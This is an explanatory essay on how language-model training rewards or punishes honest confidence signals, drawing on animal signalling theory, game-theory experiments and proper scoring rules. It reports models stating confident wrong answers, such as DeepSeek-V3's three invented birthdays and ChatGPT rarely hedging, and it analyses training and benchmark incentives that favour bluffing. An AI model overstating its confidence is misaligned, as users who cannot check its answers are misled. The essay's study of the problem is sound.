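# What selection pressures produce honest confidence signals in trained models

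## What is an honest confidence signal, and what does it mean for training to select one?

Many people now use large language models to look things up, and some of the answers are false. A reader who cannot check an answer has little to go on except how confident it sounds, so it matters whether confident answers are more likely to be correct. Biologists and economists have long studied the same problem in animal displays and job applicants' credentials, which may or may not reflect the qualities they are taken to show. How confident a language model sounds is a result of training, which makes some replies more frequent and others rarer.

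In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew them (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A correct answer would also have been four digits and a hyphen, so a reader who saw only one of these replies could not have told from its form whether the model knew the date.

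A model can express confidence with a number ("80% sure"), with a hedge such as "probably", by asserting something without reservation, or by abstaining ("I don't know"). Expressed confidence, written c, places all of these on a scale from 0 to 1, though words convert to numbers only roughly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. It also describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

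This use of "honest" comes from biology, where it refers to a signal's reliability rather than the signaller's sincerity. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) call a signal reliable if some feature of it correlates consistently with an attribute of the signaller or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute. For example, larger male frogs croak at a lower pitch, so if females do better by mating with larger males, pitch is a reliable signal of size. The correlation can be fairly weak, as long as receivers do better on average by heeding the signal than by ignoring it.

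For a language model, the hidden attribute is its chance of being right, p, which is how often this model's answers of this kind to such questions are correct. An honest confidence signal is an expression that reliably informs the receiver about p. Bluffing means expressing more confidence than p warrants, or answering when p is too low to justify an answer. Neither term implies that the model has intentions. Searcy and Nowicki classify a false alarm as deceit if it benefits the caller and as error if it doesn't. For a model, the closest equivalent to that benefit is reward during training, so the reply alone isn't enough to determine whether a wrong birthday is an accident or a habit that training rewarded.

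### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three models give the same answers to ten questions, six right and four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Answer | Correct? | Varied model | Flat model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 60% | 100% |
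| 6 | yes | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | yes | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | no | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | no | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| ECE (lower is better) | | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.205 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Calibration is how closely a model's expressed confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Four of the varied model's five answers at 90% confidence are right, a gap of 0.10, and two of its five answers at 40% confidence are right, a gap of zero, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The flat model gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

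By this measure the flat model is the best of the three, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers are false, because every answer gets 60%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant 0.6 to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the varied model, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower confidence in 2 and equal confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24, or 0.71. The other two models produce only ties and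 score 0.5, the same as chance.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The varied model scores (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16)/10 = 0.205, which is better than the flat model's 0.24 because lower scores are better. Separating two groups that differ in accuracy lowers the varied model's score by 0.04, and overclaiming in the upper group raises it by 0.005. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which makes it usable as a training reward.

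Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the varied model gave confidences of 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%, its ECE would rise to about 0.30, but its AUROC would stay at 0.71. A user who tracked how often answers at each level were correct could map the two levels back to 90% and 40%. Relabelling wouldn't help with the flat model, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

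A model whose confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones must withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors by abstaining. According to Yona and colleagues, published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

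### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination compare the confidence a model expresses with the facts. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares it with the model's internal uncertainty. A common way to estimate internal confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and count how many of the new answers contradict the first. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the score for a reply with N assertions as 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|. Its example is a reply calling Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". Suppose the first assertion has a decisiveness of 1 and no repeated answer contradicts it, while "possibly" gives the second a decisiveness of 0.4 although 90% of repeated answers agree on the year. The score is then 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the model loses points because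 it hedged more on the year than its internal confidence warranted.

The birthday replies fail this test. Three tries gave three incompatible dates, a sign of low internal confidence, yet the model stated each one without hedging. But a model that had learned one wrong date and repeated it without hedging on every try would be perfectly faithful and would still mislead its user. Faithfulness helps the user only to the extent that the model's internal uncertainty tracks p.

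Hedging words may convey even less. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether a model uses a word like "perhaps" with a consistent meaning, even if that meaning is its own. The internal confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable within a task but varied between tasks, and the phrases covered only a narrow range of confidence. Much of their apparent order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings of the phrases on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences.

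### Three stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words that follow more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that this objective leads to calibration, and that tests of pretrained models have found related forms of it. However, it is the probabilities the model gives to different continuations that are calibrated, not its tone, which it learns from the text. People who write down a birthday seldom hedge it, so a pretrained model that spreads its probability evenly over three dates will state one of them as plainly as its sources would. Some errors are unavoidable at this stage even with flawless data. In a simplified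 setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Preference tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant. People, or another model used in their place, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the standard formula, the chance that reply A beats reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so A is more likely to win the larger its lead in score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts the language model towards replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Confidence affects the reward only through its effect on the judges, and the same is true of accuracy if the judges did not look up the date.

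When a question has a known answer, as in mathematics or programming, a program can grade the model's response. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, explain that the reward is usually 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In the algorithm they use, the model writes several answers to one question, and each update makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Because this reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model expresses, a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer.

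### Training as a signalling game

When an animal signals, a receiver responds, and the response affects how many offspring the signaller leaves. In training, the model corresponds to the signaller, p to the hidden quality, and reward to fitness. The receiver is the grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, because its response affects what the model does next. Selection pressure is the tendency of training to make some outputs more frequent because they score higher.

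Users are a second receiver of the signal, but they have less influence on training. A user who copies a wrong birthday into a calendar bears the loss, but the model's weights don't change unless someone records that loss and turns it into a score. Chat ratings capture part of the loss at best, because people rate an answer when they read it and may discover the error weeks later or never. The grader's standards set the pressure on confidence, and they protect users only to the extent that they reflect users' losses.

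Experimental evidence supports describing this process as selection. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name used. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although the underlying questions were the same. The set-up is artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that a trait can spread because it accompanies rewarded replies. An assured tone could presumably spread in the same way without any grader favouring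 it.

Training is mathematically similar to natural selection, but not identical. Let q be the share of outputs that show some behaviour, r its average reward and r̄ the average reward of all outputs. In the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, q changes at the rate q(r − r̄), so behaviours with above-average reward become more common. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) applies this equation to training but calls it an idealisation, because ordinary gradient ascent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights towards higher reward, adds a further factor of q, which makes rare behaviours spread more slowly. Suppose a model can only answer or abstain, and abstaining gets the higher reward. Under the replicator equation, the odds of abstaining grow at the same percentage rate whatever their starting value. Under plain gradient ascent, they grow about 25 times more slowly when the model abstains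 once in a hundred replies than when it abstains half the time. A model that rarely says "I don't know" may therefore be slow to learn to say it, even when doing so gets a higher reward.

The analogy is even looser in other ways. Training adjusts one set of weights, with no population of models competing and leaving offspring, so the rivals are alternative outputs of a single model. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect animal signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable enough that receivers gain overall by responding. Animals that lost by responding would tend to stop. A reward model can't stop responding, so if it scores confident-sounding answers too highly, it keeps doing so until a developer replaces it.

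After training, developers compare candidate models and choose which to release, which is closer to competition between whole models. Kalai and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmark scores guide this choice, as well as earlier ones about data and algorithms. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would release the model that guesses more, regardless of the reward used to train it.

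## What keeps a signal honest when overclaiming pays?

In a signalling game, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver has to act on the sender's signal. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had students in Budapest play a simple version. A computer made half the senders high-quality and half low-quality. Each sender showed one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to hand over a resource. Any sender who got the resource won 1,200 forints. The receiver won the same amount only by giving the resource to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

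Suppose one symbol comes to stand for high quality, and any sender can use it without effort or penalty. Low-quality senders then do best by using it too. Once they all do, receivers can't infer quality from the symbol and have no reason to respond to it. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because senders of both qualities give the same signal and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, senders of different quality give different signals, so receivers can infer the quality.

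Yet many signals in nature do inform receivers, even where bluffing would seem to benefit the sender. Biologists and economists have suggested that senders and receivers may want the same thing, that honest signals may take a lot of resources to produce, that some signals may be impossible to fake, and that receivers may punish bluffs.

### Common interest

A sender gains nothing by misleading a receiver if the same response is best for both. The cells of one body, which signal to each other with hormones, are an example, though conflicts can arise even there. Signals between such senders and receivers can be cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

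In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still inform a receiver when the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, but that the number of distinct messages shrinks as their interests diverge. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, looked for the same relationship in a wider range of games. In each game, the sender sees which of three equally likely states the world is in and sends one of three free signals, and the receiver then chooses one of three acts. They drew the payoffs at random and scored common interest by comparing how the two players ranked the acts in each state, from 0 for opposite rankings in every state to 1 for identical ones.

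Among 1,500 games at each level of common interest, the share with an equilibrium that used informative signals rose steadily with common interest. A few games had such an equilibrium even when common interest scored zero. In one of these, the receiver's acts carried 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. Ambiguity makes this possible, because the sender gives the same signal in two states. The receiver would like to exploit the sender in one state, but the same act would turn out very badly for the receiver in the other, so the receiver settles for a compromise. The arrangement is fragile because the receiver in this example could ignore the signals without losing anything. Cheap talk alone is therefore an unreliable source of honesty when the conflict is strong.

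### Handicaps

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are honest because they handicap the animals that send them. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the history of the idea. Zahavi's main example was the peacock, whose long tail plumes he thought endangered it. A weak male with such plumes would probably die before breeding, so a female who mates with a long-plumed male gets "an individual which has survived a test". Zahavi later emphasized waste, arguing that an animal that can squander resources proves it has plenty. The economist Thorstein Veblen had explained the luxuries of the rich in much the same way in 1899.

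Many biologists doubted Zahavi's proposal at first. John Maynard Smith pointed out that the female's offspring could inherit the handicap along with the quality. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Three early mathematical models also failed to support the proposal.

Zahavi published a different version in 1977. In it, males adjust their displays to their condition because a display of a given size burdens a weak male more than a strong one. The economist Michael Spence had developed an almost identical model of the job market a few years earlier. In his model, a degree can be a credible sign of ability if able students find it easier to earn.

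Alan Grafen gave this version a mathematical form in 1990. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) represents his model with a payoff function in which a male's fitness is r^0.3 × q^s. Here r is the strength of the female's response, q is the male's quality, between 0.2 and 0.8, and s is the size of his signal. The first factor stands for mating success and the second for survival. If a male with a quality of 0.8 raises his signal from 1 to 2, his survival falls by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64, while the survival of a male with a quality of 0.2 falls by four fifths, from 0.20 to 0.04. A given increase in the female's response raises both males' mating success by the same percentage, so the better male maximises his fitness with a larger signal, and females can infer quality from the size of the signal.

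Grafen concluded that a trait signaling quality "must be a handicap". His paper persuaded most of the field, and the handicap principle became the standard explanation of honest signals.

### Index signals

Some signals may be honest because a low-quality sender is physically unable to produce them. Maynard Smith first called these "revealing handicaps", but he and David Harper later reclassified them as index signals because they are reliable without any extra burden on the sender. The pitch of a frog's croak would be an index signal if a small male's vocal apparatus couldn't produce a low note. Markings can work in a similar way. Lachmann and colleagues mention stripes that make an animal's body size easier to judge. Producing such stripes need not burden the animal, and on a small animal they only make its small size more obvious.

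An index's reliability depends on the physical link between signal and quality. A correlation between the two doesn't establish that link, because the same correlation could arise if signaling is harder on individuals in poor condition, or if others punish dishonest signalers. Penn and Számadó therefore recommend calling a trait a putative index until someone demonstrates the link.

### Punishment

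Male sparrows have black bibs, and birds with larger bibs tend to win disputes. Growing a few more dark feathers takes very few resources, so the resources required can't explain why weak males don't all grow large bibs. The usual explanation, which some biologists dispute, is that other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength.

According to Lachmann and colleagues, sparrows can rely on a signal that takes little effort to produce, while peacocks can't, because other sparrows can easily check it. A rival that doubts a sparrow's bib can come closer or start a fight. A peahen that doubts a male's plumes has no such test, because his genetic quality shows only later, in the survival and fertility of her offspring, when she can no longer punish him.

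Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, tested the punishment explanation on the Princess of Burundi cichlid, an African lake fish that lives in groups with a strict rank order. It has a black facial stripe that it can quickly darken or pale by moving pigment within its skin cells. In 20 staged fights between fish of the same sex and similar size, winners finished with dark stripes and losers with pale ones. The researchers then artificially darkened or paled the stripes, or applied a sham treatment as a control. Each fish received two of the three treatments and faced a mirror after each. Cichlids attack their reflections as if they were rivals, and a reflection always matches the fish in size and strength, so the stripe was the main difference between treatments.

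Reflections with darkened stripes met the most aggression, 2.6 times as much as the controls, whereas they should have met the least if a dark stripe simply frightened opponents. Paled stripes drew 1.5 times as much as the controls, so the fish also punished signals that understated aggressive intent. Both alterations took the stripe beyond the range of the unaltered fish, so some of the aggression may have been a reaction to an odd-looking face. Bachmann and colleagues also measured attacks rather than their effect on survival or breeding. But the experiment put a false signal on an animal and recorded what happened to it, which researchers can't do by measuring ordinary honest signals.

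Punishment may also keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. Lachmann and colleagues argue that if honesty depends on the cost of making a signal, selection favours senders who reduce that cost, and enough such reductions could make the signal unreliable. Senders have no such control over what receivers do to them. But receivers make mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too, so selection should favour signals that are hard to misread.

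### Do honest signals have to be costly?

The sparrow's bib suggests that a signal can do little harm to honest senders but serious harm to bluffers. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example, in which signalling any quality up to one's own is harmless and signalling a higher one is fatal. Everyone then signals their true quality, and receivers can trust every signal, even though every sender would like to seem better. The penalty for exaggerating keeps the system stable, although no one incurs it in equilibrium.

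The loss needn't be so drastic. Lachmann and colleagues apply the idea to a 1991 model by Charles Godfray in which chicks beg for food. A chick that gets r units of food gains 1 − e^(−rq), where a lower q means a hungrier chick. Each unit reduces the parent's future offspring by 0.08. These would be the chick's full siblings, so half of that loss counts against the chick's evolutionary interest. For a chick with q = 1, the best amount is about 2.5 units for the parent but 3.2 for the chick. At 2.5 units, extra food is still worth a net 0.04 per unit to the chick, so it would exaggerate its hunger if begging did it no harm.

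To remove the temptation, the cost of begging has to rise by 0.04 per unit at the honest request, but the total cost there can be low. Lachmann and colleagues construct a smooth cost function that is almost flat below the honest request, rises at exactly 0.04 per unit there, and soon reaches a rate of about 0.08 beyond it. An honest chick's total cost is less than 0.001. The bend has to be sharp because the more gradually the slope increases, the more cost an honest chick has already incurred by the time the slope reaches 0.04.

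#### How cheap speech can be honest

Speech is an obvious problem for the handicap principle, because a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one, and people talk to others whose interests conflict with theirs. Lachmann and colleagues suggest that listeners provide the missing deterrent by penalizing speakers. If a dealer sells a car that does 20 miles per gallon and claims it does 30, the buyer may sue him or ruin his reputation. If he claims 10, the buyer is unlikely to mind, although the statement is just as false. The penalty therefore rises steeply when the dealer overclaims but stays flat when he underclaims, which makes it possible for signals to be honest without being hard to produce.

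The effort of producing a signal couldn't keep speakers honest in a language built from words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food by naming a goat, a rabbit or an apple and then a number from one to three. Saying "two" would have to take enough effort to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, but then it would never be worth asking for two apples. Listeners can avoid this problem by penalising a false claim as a whole, and because they can also gossip about liars, the penalty may come from people who never heard the lie.

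Lachmann and colleagues call this a sketch, because a full account would also have to explain how anyone benefits from punishing liars. They still expect people to use costly signals in one-time encounters, for qualities that nobody can check, and when the gain from a successful lie exceeds the loss from the likely punishment.

#### The case against the handicap principle

Penn and Számadó go further and call the handicap principle erroneous. They consider Zahavi's original argument circular, because he first explained costly signals by their reliability and then explained their reliability by their cost. They also reject his description of the costs as waste, since plumes that shorten a male's life but bring him more offspring raise his fitness. Zahavi answered that signals evolve under a separate process, "signal selection", which favours waste, but he never explained how it would work.

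On their reading, Grafen's model supports Zahavi's 1977 hypothesis and not the handicap principle. Males in the model don't benefit from waste, and their signals evolve despite the burden of producing them. Each male signals only as much as is worthwhile for a male of his quality, and females can judge his quality from how much he signals.

Field evidence has also raised problems for the principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which nestlings' begging used much less energy than biologists had assumed. It also cites studies that found that the peacock's train doesn't hinder movement, and that males with longer trains even take off faster. Such evidence can refute the claim that a particular signal is a burden, but it can't settle what keeps the signal honest, because the burden on a bluffer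 could be quite different.

#### The trade-off function

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues generalise the argument to any game in which quality and response vary continuously. A sender of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, such as food. Let ẑ be the amount the receiver would choose to give if it could see q directly. The sender's fitness is the benefit of getting z, written B, plus a trade-off function T, which contains every other effect of asking for that amount. For honesty to be stable, the sender's fitness must be highest at z = ẑ. This requires T to have the form

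T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The first term, D(q), is the level of the trade-off when the sender is honest and z − ẑ is zero. Honest signalling is costly if D is negative and free if D is zero. If D is positive, the sender benefits from signalling whatever the receiver does.

The second term sets the slope. B′(ẑ) is the rate at which the benefit grows as the sender asks for slightly more than the honest amount, and T must fall at the same rate. Otherwise the sender could gain by asking for a little more or a little less. The third term, in which B″ measures how the benefit curve bends, makes the honest request a fitness peak if ε > 0. The conditions for honesty don't restrict D or the later terms.

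A simple example shows why the level of D doesn't matter. Suppose the benefit equals z, the receiver wants to give an amount equal to q, and ε is 1. Then B′ is 1, B″ is 0, and the sender's fitness is q + D(q) − (z − q)². A sender with a quality of 0.6 who asks for 0.8 gains 0.2 in benefit but loses 0.24 through the trade-off, leaving it 0.04 worse off than an honest sender of the same quality. The difference is the same whether D is −0.3, 0 or 0.3, because D adds the same amount to both senders' fitness.

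The same example shows why the trade-off must depend on quality. At a request of 0.8, a sender with a quality of 0.8 that asks for slightly more gains 1 per unit and loses 1 per unit. A sender with a quality of 0.6 would lose 1.4 per unit for the same increase. If both lost the same amount, they would have the same best request, and the receiver couldn't tell them apart.

In models like Grafen's, fitness is the product of B and T, so their percentage changes must cancel. If a slightly larger signal raises mating success by 1%, it must lower survival by 1%. The required slope of T therefore depends on its level, but Számadó, Zachar and colleagues find free and even beneficial honest signals in these models too.

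The result describes only what happens close to the honest report. It does not show how a population would get there, or whether it might settle at a partly dishonest equilibrium instead.

#### What defenders of costly signalling can still claim

Two common assumptions imply that honest signals are costly. One is that cost always rises with the strength of the signal, and the other is that the lowest-quality senders don't signal and incur no cost, so anyone who does signal must incur some. Számadó and colleagues accept that these assumptions may be realistic in some cases and object only to treating the result as a general law. Begging by chicks may be one such case. If the main danger is that predators hear the noise, each cry carries about the same risk for every chick, and Lachmann and colleagues agree that honest begging would then be costly. They also expect honest signalling to be costly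 for peacocks, because physiology is unlikely to produce a cost curve with a sharp bend at each male's true quality.

Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry argue that costly signalling theory explains why honest signals evolve at all, and that physical constraints are one of the mechanisms by which they do. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues accept that constraints can be such a mechanism but reject the broader claim about costly signalling.

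Part of the disagreement is about words. Economists call any model with a cost term "costly signalling", whereas biologists usually use the term for Zahavi's principle. The theory holds up in the economists' sense, because both sides agree that bluffing must bring a worse balance of costs and benefits than honesty. But its defenders can no longer infer that a signal is honest because it is costly. To find out why a signal is reliable, a biologist has to know what would happen to an animal that exaggerated it, and the costs to honest animals don't reveal this.

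#### A test with human players

Számadó, Samu and Takács varied cost and trade-offs separately in their game with 196 students. A high-quality sender paid 100 forints, nothing, or −100 forints (a bonus) for the strong signal. The researchers independently varied how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one. In the first condition, it cost no more for anyone. In the second, it cost everyone 1,500 forints more, which exceeds the prize of 1,200. In the third, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more, so it was worth sending only for high-quality senders. Each student played three of the nine combinations, for 20 rounds each.

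| Extra cost of the strong signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for all senders | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

The amount high-quality senders paid had no significant effect on how often signals were honest, which was 59% of the time with the bonus, 57% when the strong signal was free and 60% when it cost 100 forints. The extra cost of bluffing had a large effect, and receivers did better than chance only in the third condition.

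This is good evidence that differences in cost between senders matter, but weaker evidence that the price of honesty doesn't, because that price varied by only 200 forints in total, against a prize of 1,200. In the third condition, a high-quality sender received 100 forints for the strong signal but would have received 300 for the weak one. The strong signal can therefore be called beneficial, because it earned a bonus, or costly, because sending it meant giving up 200 forints.

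Even in the third condition, the students fell well short of a separating equilibrium. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weak signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong one. Számadó, Samu and Takács suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the best strategy. The students also switched between roles, which may have made them more willing to be honest, since receivers and high-quality senders both do better when signals are informative.

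### How signals collapse or half-survive

Receivers can't punish bluffing if they can't check a claim or can't find the sender again afterwards. Something about how the signal is produced then has to keep it honest. If nothing does, and interests conflict strongly, senders will probably pool, meaning they all send the same signal whether or not it is true, and receivers will ignore it.

A penalty that is the same for all senders can also fail, however large it is. In the students' second condition, the penalty for the strong signal outweighed the benefit for every sender, and receivers did no better than chance. But signals can still be honest under an equal penalty if senders differ in how much they benefit. In Godfray's model, a given amount of begging harms all chicks equally, but food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a well-fed one, so begging can be an honest signal of hunger.

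#### Weak punishment

Punishment keeps signals honest only if it is severe enough and reaches the bluffers. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulates 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. Each agent signals a caste, and 85% signal falsely at the start. When two agents fight, the stronger wins and takes some of the loser's resources, or more if the loser's signal was false. A top-caste winner, for example, takes 75% from an honest loser and everything from a dishonest one. Punishing therefore benefits the punisher, which answers the question that Lachmann and colleagues left open, at least for this kind of contest. When an agent runs low on resources, a new one replaces it and copies the signaling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste.

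At these settings, deception almost disappeared over two million rounds. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the settings, it died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste still signalled falsely at the end. These agents posed as weaker than they were, presumably luring opponents into unwinnable fights, and held three to four times the resources of honest members of their caste. The punishment falls only on losers, and top-caste agents lose only to each other, so they seldom suffer it.

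When Clark and Kimbrough cut the punishment, the agents' starting resources and their living costs to a tenth of the original settings, deception persisted in every caste and didn't decline at all in the top one. The top-caste result is weak evidence about the effect of punishment, because that caste averaged a single death in two million rounds. With almost no replacement, selection had little chance to change anything.

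#### Hybrid equilibria

Signaling can also fall between full honesty and collapse, with some senders bluffing and receivers believing only some signals. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies this state in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to illustrate the handicap principle. A child is either needy or healthy, and its parent, who can't tell which, can give the child a resource or keep it. Without the resource, a needy child loses *a* in fitness and a healthy one loses *b*, which is smaller. The parent loses *d* in fitness by giving the resource away, and the child loses *c* by signaling need. Because the two are related, each counts a share *k* of the other's gains and losses as its own.

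A healthy child gains b − kd from getting the resource. If a signal costs at least that much, healthy children stay silent and the signal is fully honest, as long as needy children still find it worth sending. Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.5, d is 0.4 and k is 0.5. A healthy child then gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so a cost of 0.3 would keep the signal honest, but a cost of 0.1 would be too low.

With a cost of 0.1, no simple strategy is stable. If parents believe every signal, healthy children start to signal too. If all children signal and half of them are healthy, parents do better to give nothing. And if parents give nothing, signalling isn't worth its cost. The stable outcome is a mixture, which game theorists call a hybrid equilibrium. If half of the children are needy, every needy child signals, a third of the healthy ones do too, and parents respond to a third of the signals. A healthy child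 who signals then has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.3, so the expected gain equals the cost of 0.1. Three quarters of the signals come from needy children, which leaves parents indifferent between giving and keeping.

The signal remains useful, because it raises the probability of need from 50% to 75%, and silence shows that a child is healthy. In the simplest version of the evolutionary model, populations near this point circle it without settling there. Bluffing spreads while parents are trusting, trust then falls, and bluffing declines until trust can recover.

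Kane and Zollman simulated the replicator equation for separate populations of parents and children to see which outcome evolution would favour. They drew 1,000 games at random and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. When the only signal reduced the child's fitness enough to support full honesty, very few starting points led to honesty in almost half of the games. They then gave children two signals, one that reduced fitness enough to support full honesty and one that didn't. In the vast majority of games, the hybrid equilibrium with the second signal was more likely than full honesty.

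The exception was a signal that cost almost nothing. In a hybrid equilibrium, parents respond to a share c/(b − kd) of signals, so the share falls in proportion to the cost. In the example above, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.03 would reduce the share from a third to a tenth, and at zero cost parents would ignore the signal. A signal whose cost is far too low for full honesty can therefore still influence receivers, as long as the cost is above zero.

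Kane and Zollman left open whether hybrid equilibria exist in nature. In field data, a hybrid equilibrium could easily look like honest signaling with random errors. To tell the two apart, biologists would have to check for systematic variation in how senders signal and how receivers respond.

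## Which reward functions make the truthful report the best one?

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence c, and a grader then checks whether the answer is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write f(c) for the reward for a right answer and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. If the model's answers of this kind are right with probability p, its average reward is

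E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

Training favours the value of c that maximises E. A reward selects for honesty if that value is p for every p. Most examples below use p = 0.6, so the truthful report is 60%.

### Rewards that ignore confidence or push it to an extreme

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 whether it reports 0%, 60% or 100% confidence. The truthful report therefore gets the same reward as any other, and the confidence the model ends up expressing depends on other things, such as its behavior before this stage of training.

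Rewarding confidence in right answers and penalising it equally in wrong ones encourages extreme reports rather than truthful ones. Suppose the reward is +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which grows with c, so the best report is 100%. The same is true for any probability p above one half, and below one half the best report is 0%. Deducting the gap between confidence and outcome (1 − c for a right answer, c for a wrong one) has the same effect, because the average reward again changes by 2p − 1 for each unit of c.

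### Proper scoring rules

Squaring the gap solves the problem. If the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, its average is

E = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't contain c, and the term before it is zero at c = p and negative everywhere else, so the truthful report is best for every p. At p = 0.6, a model's expected reward is −0.24 for reporting 60%, −0.28 for reporting 80% and −0.40 for reporting 100%. This reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

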